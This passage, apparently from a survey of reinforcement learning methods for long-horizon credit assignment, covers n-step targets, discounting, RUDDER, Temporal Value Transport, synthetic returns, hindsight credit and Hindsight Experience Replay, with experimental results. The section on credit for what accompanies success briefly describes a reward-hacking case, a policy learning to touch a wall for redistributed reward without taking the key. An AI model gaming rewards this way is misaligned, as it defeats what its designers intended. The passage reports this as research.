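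### Longer targets and poor data

A 64-step target cuts the number of links in the chain by a factor of 64, much as the long segments did for OpenAI Five's win predictor. But a longer target also includes more of the recorded actions, some of which may have been mistakes. The rewards recorded after a mistake show what happened to whoever made it, while the critic is supposed to predict what the policy in training would achieve.

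Xu and colleagues put both effects into one approximate formula for the squared error at the start:

error² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here n is the length of the target, L is the TD loss, and A is the average amount by which a recorded action falls short of what the trained policy would have achieved. With n = 64, H = 4,096 and L = 0.01, the first term is 0.64. If the recorded actions are perfect, the typical error is 0.8, compared with 6.4 for a one-step target. If they fall short by 0.01 on average, the second term is about 1,626 and the error is 40. In this example, the 64-step target has a larger error than the one-step target once the average shortfall passes about 0.0016. Mistakes add up without cancelling because a recorded action can at best equal the optimal one, so every mistake lowers the target.

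To test this, the researchers took recorded runs of 64 actions and replaced some of the later actions with wrong ones in up to 75 percent of the runs. The 64-step critic failed as soon as any runs were corrupted. The one-step critic was unaffected, because its targets include no later recorded action, but its error still grew with H.

The same trade-off appears in simulated robot tasks. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a puzzle in which a robot arm presses a grid of 16 buttons. On data from a fairly competent controller, an n-step critic solved 46 percent of test problems and a one-step critic solved 26 percent. On much noisier data, the n-step critic solved none and the one-step critic solved 29 percent.

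*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* replaces the fixed n with a decision at every recorded action. It trains a model to imitate the behaviour in the data and draws candidate actions from it, four in the main experiments. If the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best candidate, the target continues through it. Otherwise the target stops there and uses the critic's prediction. If the recorded actions after the current one are good, good and bad, the target includes the rewards from the two good actions and uses the critic's prediction from the state where the bad one was taken.

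On the corrupted locks, this method had lower error than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, it reached an average success rate of 74 percent, against 49 percent for the best ordinary TD method, which used eight-step targets. The improvement came from leaving most targets short and extending only those that passed the test. Of the method's targets, 77 percent covered a single step, 17 percent covered two, and none covered more than six of the sixteen available steps.

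The method uses the critic's ranking of actions to decide which data to trust. If the critic misjudges a distant consequence, as KataGo did with rings of stones, the method can reject the data that would have corrected the error.

### Discounting caps the error and hides the reward

Lowering γ also limits how much error accumulates. The one-step error k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, so distant errors add almost nothing to the sum. At γ = 0.99, independent one-step errors of 0.1 produce a typical total error of at most 0.71, however long the task. The table shows the drawback of lowering γ.

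| γ | Typical error over 1,000 steps | Typical error over 4,096 steps | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1 |

Suppose a reward of 100 lies 1,000 steps away. At γ = 1 it adds 100 to the correct prediction, and the typical error is 3.2. At γ = 0.99 it adds 0.004, and the typical error is 0.71, more than 160 times larger. Discounting reduces the error but reduces the distant reward far more. The lower γ does make the critic more reliable about near rewards, since a reward of 100 ten steps away still adds 90, against the same error of 0.71. One-step errors in real networks would probably shrink along with the values, so these figures exaggerate the problem at low γ, but a weight of 0.00004 still leaves little to learn from.

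Discounting also flattens the critic's predictions far from a goal. If every step has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps from the goal has a value of about −99.3, and moving one step closer raises it by only 0.007. Venugopal and colleagues tested how small errors affect such predictions in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. They calculated the values along five expert routes and added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percent of the value, at each step back from the goal. Along a good route, the value should never fall as the robot approaches the goal, but the noisy predictions became more and more uneven toward the start, with many states rated above the next state on the route. A policy that follows such a critic can get stuck at a state the critic overrates. Because the noise was artificial, the test measures how sensitive the values are to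 errors but not how noisy a trained critic is.

They addressed this by giving the agent a reward at every step. They trained a model on the recorded data to predict which states tend to follow an action, then rewarded actions whose likely future states lay closer to the goal. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged under certain assumptions, including that the data covers the task well. With the same algorithm, the average success rate over 13 tasks rose from 20 percent with sparse rewards to 44 percent with the new rewards. However, they expect the method to help little on a large combination lock, where trajectories from almost every state in the data end far from the goal.

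*Reward Tweaking* (2020) trained TD3, a widely used algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on a task with a fixed time limit, scored by total undiscounted reward. TD3 failed once γ went above 0.99, and the paper concluded that practical algorithms have a maximum workable discount factor. That limit depends on the method. In 2026, Xu and colleagues trained at γ = 0.9999 on robot tasks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, using decisions that each covered 25 steps, and reached an average success rate of 82 percent. They ran each task only once. OpenAI Five had already worked at γ = 0.99984, with frequent shaped rewards.

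### Shorter horizons as protection against overfitting

Planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy even when the policy is judged over the longer one. In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues studied agents that estimate how the world works from limited data and then compute the best plan in the estimated world. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their result, a bound on the loss from planning with a lower γ than the one used to judge the plan. The loss comes partly from neglecting distant rewards, which increases as the planning γ falls, and partly from errors in the estimated world, which do more damage as γ rises.

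The second effect resembles overfitting. At γ = 0, the best action depends only on the immediate reward, so errors in predicting what happens next cannot change it. As γ rises, more policies could be best in some possible world, so errors in the agent's estimate of the world have more chances to make a bad policy look best. Jiang and colleagues found that intermediate values of γ did best, and that the best value rose as the estimate improved. *POMRL* (2022) found the same pattern when an agent learns a series of related tasks. More data, or more weight on accurate prior knowledge of how the world works, reduced the loss and lengthened the best horizon.

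The best γ also depends on where the rewards are. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* tested this in a small grid world with 40 rewards in two clusters, scoring agents by their total undiscounted reward. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and about 32 when they were spread out, and it lengthened further when each cluster held fewer rewards. In another task, with a single large prize that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

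These horizons are surprisingly short for tasks that allowed thousands of steps, especially since the agents stored their values in a table, where no network errors could accumulate. One likely reason is that the agent's input included its position and direction but not which rewards it had already collected. Long-range predictions from a given square therefore averaged over visits with many rewards left and visits with few. Short-range predictions are less affected by this. The study used small grids, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is elsewhere.

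The work on overfitting gives designers a reason to choose a short objective horizon even when they care about distant results. The resulting agent may do better on average and still be unable to learn about a reward 1,000 steps away, so a good score at low γ is not evidence that the agent learned to take distant consequences into account.

### Robot tasks with a billion recorded steps

The lock is an artificial task. Park and colleagues tested whether more data would fix a critic in more realistic ones, using simulated robots and up to one billion recorded steps, a thousand times more than usual for such experiments. In one task, a robot arm had to arrange eight cubes. Two others used grids of 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also changes its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. The only signal was whether the robot had reached the goal.

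The researchers removed many of the usual difficulties by giving the networks exact positions instead of camera images and choosing test goals that did not require going far outside the data. Scripted controllers had produced the data by performing random tasks, such as picking up a cube and putting it somewhere else. The agent had to combine these behaviours into a long sequence that reached a given goal.

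None of the four standard methods could solve all four tasks. One imitated the recorded actions. Two used one-step TD learning, with different safeguards against actions missing from the data. The fourth, contrastive reinforcement learning, learned directly which states tend to follow an action, without TD targets. All four scored zero on the eight-cube task even with a billion steps of data. They improved with more data on easier versions, with two cubes or 16 buttons, which makes poor data an unlikely explanation. The researchers also tried a network with 591 million parameters, Transformers, longer training and several other changes, but none was as effective overall as reducing the horizon.

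"Reducing the horizon" here means shortening the chain of decisions and predictions between the present and the goal. The discount factor stayed at 0.999, so the agent still gave future rewards the same weight. The researchers trained the critic on targets covering 25 or 50 steps and split the policy into two levels. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that reach it. Splitting the policy helps even if the critic is perfect, because the best next movement toward a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole maze, while the best movement toward a nearby subgoal is much simpler to learn.

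Their own method, SHARSA, does both. The high-level policy learns from the data to propose plausible subgoals, and a critic trained on the longer targets picks the best of 32 proposals. The low-level policy then imitates how the recorded robot moved between such points. Double SHARSA also uses a critic to choose individual actions.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded at the end of training. The first three tasks used a billion steps of data, and the maze used 100 million.

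| Method | Horizon reduced | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD (SAC+BC) | neither | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| Contrastive learning, no TD | neither | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| TD with longer targets | critic | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Two-level imitation | policy | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SHARSA | both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

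Changing the length of the critic's targets while keeping the network and the rest of the algorithm the same produced large gains on the button puzzles and in the maze. This is good evidence that the long chain of predictions was the obstacle there. The strong result for contrastive learning in the maze also supports this, although its scores varied widely between runs.

On the eight-cube task, by contrast, longer targets left the score at zero, while two-level imitation, which has no critic, reached 27 percent. SHARSA's critic did not improve on that at a billion steps. The difficulty seems to have been representing the right behaviour, and better credit assignment alone would not have solved it.

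SHARSA's score on the eight cubes fell from 36 to 21 percent as the data grew from 100 million to a billion steps, and no method ever reached one of the five test goals in the 24-button puzzle. Using two levels shortens the chain, but errors still accumulate over the remaining links. Longer targets also assume that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over short stretches. Park and colleagues list finding a simple way to use more than two levels as an open problem.

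### Why fresh data may change the picture

OpenAI Five and AlphaZero learned from games they kept playing, while the critics in the lock and robot experiments learned mostly from fixed datasets. When the data is fixed, nothing corrects a critic that overrates an action the data rarely contains. An agent that collects its own experience will try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its prediction. Its errors should therefore shrink fastest in the situations it visits.

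Fresh data also removes most of the bias in longer targets. That bias comes from the difference between the policy that produced the data and the policy being trained, and the difference is small when the agent learns from its own recent attempts. Such an agent can use long stretches of observed rewards, or the final result, though these targets are noisier.

But the offline experiments also make the problem easier in one respect, because the lock's data covered every state equally. An agent that starts with random actions has about one chance in a million of getting through 20 steps of a lock in a single attempt, so it would almost never reach the end of a long lock and get a result to propagate back to earlier steps. One way to address this is to learn from failed attempts by treating the states they reached as goals.

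Xu and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they first trained on recorded data and then let the robots collect a million steps of their own. Their method's average success rate rose from 40 to 74 percent, and its success rate in the four-legged robot's giant maze rose from 1 to 87 percent. Other methods improved too, but each had also received a million more training updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new data. The longest task, the humanoid's giant maze, remained difficult. An attempt there can last 4,000 steps, and the success rate rose only from 10 to 28 percent.

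## The key and the door: learned predictors that assign credit to early actions

Every action matters in the combination lock, but in many other tasks one early action decides the result and most of what happens afterwards has no effect on it. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *key-to-door task* to test this, and other researchers have since adopted it.

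An agent in a simulated building spends five seconds in a room where it can pick up a key, which earns nothing. It then spends 30 seconds in a second room collecting apples worth 5 points each. Finally it enters a corridor where the only reward is 10 points behind a locked door, which it needs the key to open. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so about 450 decisions separate the key from the door.

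Later versions change the lengths and rewards. The version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) has a 90-step apple room and shows the agent at every step whether it holds the key, so the agent does not have to remember this.

### Why ordinary training misses the key

At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The 10 points behind the door are therefore worth 0.07 when the agent stands next to the key, while an apple one second away is worth 4.3.

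Setting γ to 1 restores the full 10 points, but it also adds all the noise from the apples, whose number varies at random between episodes. An agent that collects every apple earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25, two and a half times the value of the door. If the agent takes the key in half its episodes and always opens the door when it has it, the 10-point difference between episodes with and without the key reaches twice its standard error only after about a hundred episodes. If the agent takes the key in one episode out of twenty, this takes more than five hundred.

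Hung and colleagues derived that when the apple rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy's updates in the key room is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. They tested this by holding the average apple reward fixed and raising the standard deviation of the total apple reward from 5 to 19 points. An agent with little or no discounting learned to fetch the key when the variation was small and did steadily worse as the variation grew. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses high-variance and low-variance versions of the task to test the same effect.

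### RUDDER: paying for changes in the forecast

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed moving the reward to the moment when the result became likely. The method trains an LSTM, a network that updates a memory as it reads a sequence, to read a finished episode and predict its total return at every step. It then replaces the original reward at each step with the change in the prediction at that step, and the agent learns from these new rewards by an ordinary method.

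Suppose for now that the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the door and no other reward. The prediction starts at 0.2, rises to 0.7 when the agent picks up the key and reaches 1.0 when it opens the door.

| Moment | Prediction, key taken | Payment | Prediction, key missed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| End of key room | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Apple room | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
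| Door | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0 |

These numbers fit an agent that takes the key in two episodes out of seven and then opens the door 70 percent of the time. Taking the key gives a reward of 0.5, and missing it gives −0.2. If the agent has the key but fails to open the door, the reward at the last step is −0.7. The difference of 0.7 between taking and missing the key equals what the key adds to the expected return, and the agent receives it in the key room instead of 450 steps later. If the return included apples, the prediction would also change as the agent found more or fewer of them, but this would affect the rewards in the apple room, not the reward for the key.

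At γ = 1, the reward RUDDER assigns to a step where the environment gives none is the same quantity as a critic's TD error. But RUDDER trains its predictor on the actual returns of finished episodes, so the outcome doesn't have to pass back through a chain of predictions. The predictor is an LSTM, so it can also use its memory of the whole episode.

Since no predictor is perfect, RUDDER adds a correction at the end of each episode, equal to the true return minus the rewards it has already assigned. The new rewards therefore add up to the original return in every episode, however poor the predictions are. Every policy keeps the same expected return, so the best policy under the original rewards remains the best. The argument requires undiscounted returns and episodes that end.

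If the predictions are exactly right for the current policy, the expected sum of the future rewards the predictor assigns is zero after every step. The action that most improves on the current policy is then the one with the highest expected immediate reward, so even myopic training would take every later consequence into account. But the correct rewards change as the policy changes, so the predictor has to be updated.

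Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks with adjustable delays. In one task, an agent can walk to a time bomb and defuse it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end of the episode, or run away and collect small rewards at once. Over 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER needed fewer episodes than TD learning, Monte Carlo learning or tree search, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. In another task, the right first two moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 points 18 steps later, while all other moves earn 50 immediately. RUDDER was also the fastest on this task.

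RUDDER's advantage was much smaller on 52 Atari games. Adding it to PPO, which also trained OpenAI Five, raised the final score on 29 games, lowered it on 23, and sped up learning on 32. The clearest gains came in four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards. They trained the predictor on chunks of 500 frames, so it could not link events further apart than that. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences, and that some of the redistributed rewards can be spurious.

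### Temporal Value Transport: crediting what the agent remembers

Hung and colleagues solved their own task with Temporal Value Transport, which uses the agent's memory to determine which moments get credit. Their agent stores a compressed record of every step and learns to look up old records when they help it predict reward or choose an action. At the door, the best predictor of the coming reward is whether the agent picked up the key, so it learns to look up records from the key room.

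A strong enough lookup triggers the transport, in which the program takes the critic's prediction just after the lookup and adds a share of it to the reward at the remembered step. Suppose the critic predicts 8 points at the door and half the weight of the lookup falls on the step where the agent took the key. With a discount of 0.9 for each transport, the program adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 points to the reward at that step.

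Of the agents compared, only Temporal Value Transport learned to take the key reliably. It used γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of 25 steps or 1.7 seconds, although the reward for taking the key came 30 seconds later. The low discount factor removed most of the noise from the apple rewards, and in the key room the variance of the return used for training was almost a hundred times smaller than that of the undiscounted return. In a harder, five-room version, the agent had to fetch a key, use it two rooms later to see a coloured square, and pick out the same colour at the end. Temporal Value Transport solved this too, by passing credit back in two jumps. The discount factor is therefore a poor guide to the behavioural horizon of an agent like this.

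RUDDER's guarantee does not apply here, because the program adds the transported reward without subtracting it elsewhere. After training on a related task, the critic's predictions in the first room exceeded the discounted reward that followed. An irrelevant lookup can also send credit to the wrong moment. On three tasks that did not need long-range credit, the agent performed as well with transport as without it on one and ended somewhat lower on the other two.

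### Remembering the past without crediting it

Hung and colleagues also used two tasks that separate memory from credit assignment. In the passive version, the agent starts in front of a coloured square, collects apples for 30 seconds and then has to choose the matching colour from four. Their memory agent solved this at γ = 0.96 without transport, because the only choice that mattered came just before the reward. In the active version, the agent must first find the square. The same agent scored only slightly above chance, succeeding when it happened to see the square. Although it could remember the colour for 30 seconds, it did not learn to look for the square.

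This distinction underlies the finding in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that Transformers lengthen an agent's memory without improving its long-term credit assignment. *Decision Transformer* (2021) reports an apparent exception, a Transformer that solves a key-to-door task after training only on records of random walks. But that model learns to predict the recorded actions given the return that followed them, so the final result labels every action in the episode directly. Imitating only the successful episodes also worked, while a TD method trained on the same records did poorly. Both successful methods used the finished episode's result, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a Transformer would help an agent that learns by TD.

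### Synthetic returns: a reward for reaching a promising state

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, trained a network to explain each reward by the states that came before it:

reward now ≈ b(current state) + g(current state) × [c(first state) + c(second state) + …]

The function b estimates the reward from the present state alone, and c gives every past state a score. The gate g, between 0 and 1, controls whether the past matters at this moment. When the agent eats an apple, b can account for the reward. At the door, the reward depends on whether the agent took the key, so the fit can improve only if c gives a high score to the state where the agent took it. As soon as the agent enters a state, it receives a multiple of that state's c score as a reward. The policy learns from these rewards by ordinary TD learning, usually alongside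 the real rewards.

The key-to-door task used to test synthetic returns had three phases, with 15 steps to take the key, 60 to collect apples worth 1 point each and at most 10 to reach a door worth 5. Over four runs each, a standard agent learned to collect the apples but did not learn to take the key consistently, while the same agent with synthetic returns learned to do both. In a second test, the agent had to catch 20 falling balls and received its whole score at the end. With synthetic returns and γ = 0.90, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps. The standard agent averaged 13 after 200 million steps, and its best results required γ = 0.99.

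The most striking result is on the Atari game *Skiing*, where the penalties for missed gates all arrive at the end of the game. The agent's best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while the best run of Agent57, the previous record holder, took 43.5 billion. In this experiment, the researchers set the weight on the game's own reward to zero. The policy trained only on the rewards the predictor assigned, so the game's reward could influence it only by training the predictor. Results varied a lot between runs and were sensitive to settings.

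The gate also relies on the assumption that each past state matters at only one later moment. Raposo and colleagues expect the method to perform worse when this assumption is false.

### Looking back from the outcome

A critic estimates what an action will lead to. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reversed the question and trained a network to estimate how likely it is that the agent took a given action, given a state that it reached later. Dividing this by the policy's ordinary probability of the action gives a ratio. The action's credit for a later reward is

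(ratio − 1) × reward

Suppose the agent takes the key in 30 percent of episodes and always opens the door with it. The agent took the key in every episode that ends behind the door, so the ratio is 1/0.3 = 3.33 and the key gets (3.33 − 1) × 10 = 23.3 points of credit. This happens in 30 percent of episodes, so the average credit is 7 points. The true advantage is also 7, since taking the key leads to 10 points and the policy averages 3. If taking the key doesn't affect whether the agent gets an apple, the ratio for the apple is 1, and the apple adds no credit or noise to the key's estimate.

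The experiments used very small tasks and averaged results over 100 runs. In one, the first choice determined whether the last state gave a reward of 1 or −1, and all the states in between looked alike. A critic that bootstrapped from those middle states could not learn which choice was better, for the same reason that a critic cannot distinguish state 4 from the dead end in the five-state example. Monte Carlo returns worked until the researchers added random rewards along the way. Hindsight credit conditioned on the later state performed best with that noise. A variant conditioned on the total return did no better than the ordinary method, because it had to model the noise too.

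Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems for future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists some of the obstacles, including the difficulty of learning the hindsight probabilities from limited data.

In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues found a deeper problem, which is that a later state often contains traces of earlier actions that didn't affect the reward. Suppose the agent's view in the apple room shows whether it holds the key. Given that view, the probability that it took the key is either 1 or 0. If the agent takes the key 30 percent of the time, taking it gets 11.7 points of credit for each 5-point apple in episodes where the agent has the key, and −5 points for each apple in episodes where it doesn't. These credits average to zero over many episodes, but in any one episode they add back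 the noise from the apples that the method was supposed to remove. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit assignment reduces exactly to plain Monte Carlo training.

Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis, replaces the later state with the reward itself. It learns how much more likely a particular reward becomes after an action than under the policy's usual mix of actions. Since apples are about as likely with the key as without it, they again have little effect on the credit given to picking up the key. They proved that, in a simplified setting with the correct probabilities, this choice has the lowest variance of the family, and that its variance never exceeds that of Monte Carlo. If the door and an apple give the same reward, the network has to learn a description of the rewarding object to tell them apart.

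In a simplified key-to-door task, counterfactual contribution analysis kept performing well as the distance between the key and the door increased, while hindsight credit assignment and the other baselines got worse. Comparison with the exact correct updates showed that its updates also had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which is good evidence about why the method works. The environments had few possible actions and were small enough for the correct updates to be calculated exactly, so these results are weaker evidence of how the method would do in a game like Dota 2.

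### Credit for what merely accompanies success

A predictor trained on few successes may be unable to distinguish a cause from things that occur alongside it. Suppose the key always lies next to a red wall. Every successful agent has visited the wall, so crediting the wall fits the records as well as crediting the key does. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, nothing in their method determines which one gets the credit.

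RUDDER's final correction protects against this only without discounting. Suppose the predictor gives a reward of 0.5 for touching the wall, and the agent touches it but doesn't take the key. The episode returns 0, so a later reward of −0.5 has to cancel the first one, and at γ = 1 the detour gains nothing. If the agent learns at γ = 0.99 and the −0.5 arrives 500 steps later, it counts for only −0.003, and touching the wall is worth almost the full 0.5. The policy may then learn to visit the wall without taking the key, a form of *reward hacking* (getting high reward in a way the designer did not want). New episodes could correct the predictor, as they could a critic that overrates an action, but a fixed dataset could not.

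Much of the work from 2026 tries to narrow down the possible explanations:

- *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares a skilled episode with a lucky one, in which the last action had no effect on the result. Of the methods tested, only its own, which calculates what would have happened under other actions, gave the skilled episode's first action more credit. It also redistributes reward in a way that preserves the best policy and pays only for actions that cause the result.
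- *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) builds a graph of explanations for events and moves reward to the causes it identifies. A cause can have its own explanation, so credit can travel back through several of them. The learner may still discount the new rewards afterwards, which could weaken distant corrections.
- Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeCredit*, start from the observation that one final result fits many step-by-step explanations. They narrow these down using the robot's position, its movement and the effort of its actions. On four simulated robots with a single reward at the end, final scores were 8 to 19 times those of a similar network without the added credit. Movement is a sensible clue for robots that have to travel, but it could mislead in a task where the right action is to wait.

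Other researchers have combined this idea with language models. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses a language model's knowledge of a task to choose what the redistributed reward should measure, and *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's redistribution to segments of a language model's reasoning.

### Where the first successes come from

All of these methods need episodes with different outcomes. If the agent has never opened the door, the correct prediction is zero at every step, so picking up the key doesn't change it. Temporal Value Transport could start learning only because the agent occasionally picked up the key by accident, and the training data for *Decision Transformer* included random walks that happened to succeed.

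*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) builds this requirement into its version of RUDDER, which starts training the predictor only after more than 256 episodes and at least two different returns. If one episode in a hundred succeeds, 256 episodes contain between two and three successes on average, and about one such batch in thirteen contains none. Because successes are scarce, Arjona-Medina and colleagues store episodes with surprising returns and replay them more often, and they suggest adding demonstrations by human experts.

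A replay buffer can reuse a rare success only after the agent has had one. In a long combination lock, which random actions almost never open, the predictor would be trained on thousands of failures with the same return and would assign no credit to any action, including the right ones.

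## Hindsight relabelling: learning from goals reached by accident

An agent that has never reached its goal still ends each attempt in some state, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to learn from those attempts. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

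The method, HER for short, needs a policy and a critic that take a goal as an input along with the current state. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal, and let the agent act until the episode ends.
2. Store every step with the original goal, and with a reward of −1 if the goal is not yet reached and 0 if it is.
3. Choose a goal that the attempt did reach, such as its final state. Store the same steps again with this goal in place of the original, and recompute the rewards.
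4. Train the critic and the policy on a random sample of both kinds of record.

Swapping the goal is valid because the goal affects which action the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to that action. The agent might have acted differently if it had been pursuing the new goal, so the training algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose, as Q-learning can. The program also needs a rule for working out which goal each state achieves. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists this rule among HER's assumptions and describes HER as the most common form of goal relabelling.

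### Flipping fifty bits

In the simplest test, the agent sees a row of n bits and must turn it into a target row. Each action flips one bit, and an episode lasts n steps. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that acts at random will almost never reach the target.

Suppose a row of four bits starts as 0000 and the target is 1111. The agent flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 2, passes through 1000, 1010 and 0010, and ends at 0110, with a reward of −1 at every step. When the program stores the attempt again with 0110 as the goal, the last flip succeeds, and TD learning can carry that success back to the earlier steps. Q-learning compares actions instead of copying them, so it does not have to reproduce the detour of flipping bit 1 twice. Once the critic has learned the values of the rows in between, its values can reflect that two flips are enough to get from 0000 to 0110.

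A Q-learning agent solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. At 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows of bits, so nearly all of the agent's targets are new to it. It can still reach them because the same rule, flipping a bit that differs, works for every target.

The same researchers trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a spot on a table, slide a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. Without relabelling, the learning algorithm solved none of these tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped a little with sliding. With HER, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, although half the training episodes in the pick-and-place task began with the box already in the gripper. The policy for that task succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot, and in all five after the researchers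 retrained it with noise in the box's position.

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) also reports experiments that rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to the target, the obvious hand-designed substitute for a distant result. Every version failed, with and without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push usually moved it the wrong way and reduced the arm's reward.

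### How far away a relabelled goal can be

A relabelled goal is a state reached later in the same recorded attempt, so an attempt of 100 steps supplies only goals 1 to 100 steps away, and most of them are near. The version of HER that worked best picks a random step and then a random later state from the same attempt. With attempts of 100 steps, about 16 percent of these goals are more than 50 steps away, and only about 0.6 percent are more than 90.

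This hardly matters in bit-flipping. Fifty random flips leave a row that differs from the starting row in about 22 bits on average, while a random target differs from it in 25, so the accidental goals are nearly as far away as the real ones. It matters much more in the combination lock, where an agent typically gets only about eleven states in after 4,096 random steps. Relabelling would teach it to reach those eleven states, but the correct action in each state is arbitrary, so this would not help it with the twelfth. It would have to return to the furthest state it had reached and explore from there.

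Discounting limits the range further, because it makes a critic's predictions nearly constant far from the goal. At the γ = 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used on the robot tasks, a goal 200 steps away has a value of −49.1, compared with −50 for a goal the agent will never reach.

The share of relabelled data matters too. On the robot tasks, four or eight relabelled copies of each step worked best, and results got worse above eight because too little of the data kept the original goals. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found the same when they added HER to an AlphaZero-style search. The agent struggled to learn with few relabelled samples and became unstable in its learning with many.

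### Joining pieces of different attempts

An agent can learn to follow paths longer than any of its recorded attempts by joining parts of them, which researchers call *stitching*. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Some recorded attempts go from state 2 to state 3 but never reach state 4. Others go from state 3 to state 4 but never pass through state 2. No attempt contains both 2 and 4, but joining the two kinds at state 3 gives a path from 2 to 4.

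TD learning can find the route. Suppose reaching state 4 earns 1 and γ = 0.9. The second group of attempts gives state 3 a value of 1. When the program trains on the step from 2 to 3, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1, so state 2 gets a value of 0.9. The critic's prediction at state 3 connects steps from different attempts.

This works only if the program trains on the step from 2 to 3 with state 4 as the goal. Relabelling with later states of the same attempt never produces that pairing. The pairing arises when the agent was aiming for state 4 and missed, or when the program takes goals from other attempts. On the robot tasks, however, goals taken at random from the whole of training worked worst of the choices the researchers compared, perhaps because most had little to do with the step being trained.

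A simpler family of methods drops the critic and trains the policy to imitate past actions. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* picks two states from the same attempt and trains the policy to repeat the action it took in the earlier state when the goal is to reach the later one. In the bit-flipping example, it would copy the pointless first flip. It also has no training example that starts in state 2 with state 4 as the goal, and more data of the same kind would not add one. A network might still choose the right action there, but nothing in its training ensures this.

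Ghugare and colleagues tested two such methods, including Decision Transformer, and both failed to stitch even with abundant data. Earlier work had reported better results, but they found that the standard datasets contained many of the supposedly unseen state-goal pairs, so they built new ones. To address the failure, they found another attempt that passed close to the goal and replaced the goal with a later state from that attempt. This raised success by a factor of up to 2.5 across ten environments. The method needs a measure of which states are close together, which is easy to define for positions in a maze but harder for camera images. *OGBench* (2024) later provided 85 datasets for goal-reaching agents, some of which test stitching directly.

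### Asking for a high return

Relabelling also works with a score in place of a goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *upside-down reinforcement learning* (2019) trains a policy to choose an action given the current state and a desired return. Decision Transformer works the same way, and it solved a key-to-door task after training on recorded random walks. Every attempt is a correct example of how to get the return it got, so actions that led to mediocre returns are, as *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) puts it, optimal supervision "for a mediocre policy". After training, the user asks for a high return, though the policy may not be able to achieve it.

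Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when it can. Given unlimited data, the learned probability of an action is

(how often the data took the action) × (chance of the requested return after it) / (chance of the requested return overall)

Using the final return as a label gives the best policy if the environment is deterministic and the best possible return appears in the data. The second condition becomes much harder to meet as tasks get longer. In one example, the first choice leads to one of two branches. The better branch gives a reward of 1 per step for an action that the recorded attempts took one time in ten. The worse branch gives 0.5 per step for an action they took half the time. A modest return is more common in the worse branch, so an agent asked for one goes there.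 Only a return above half the length of the task singles out the better branch, and for a task of 20 steps at most one recorded attempt in ten billion has such a return. TD learning only needs data containing each individual step, because it combines the steps into a full sequence itself. Using the final return as a label avoids the critic's accumulated errors, but in this example it needs exponentially more data as the horizon grows.

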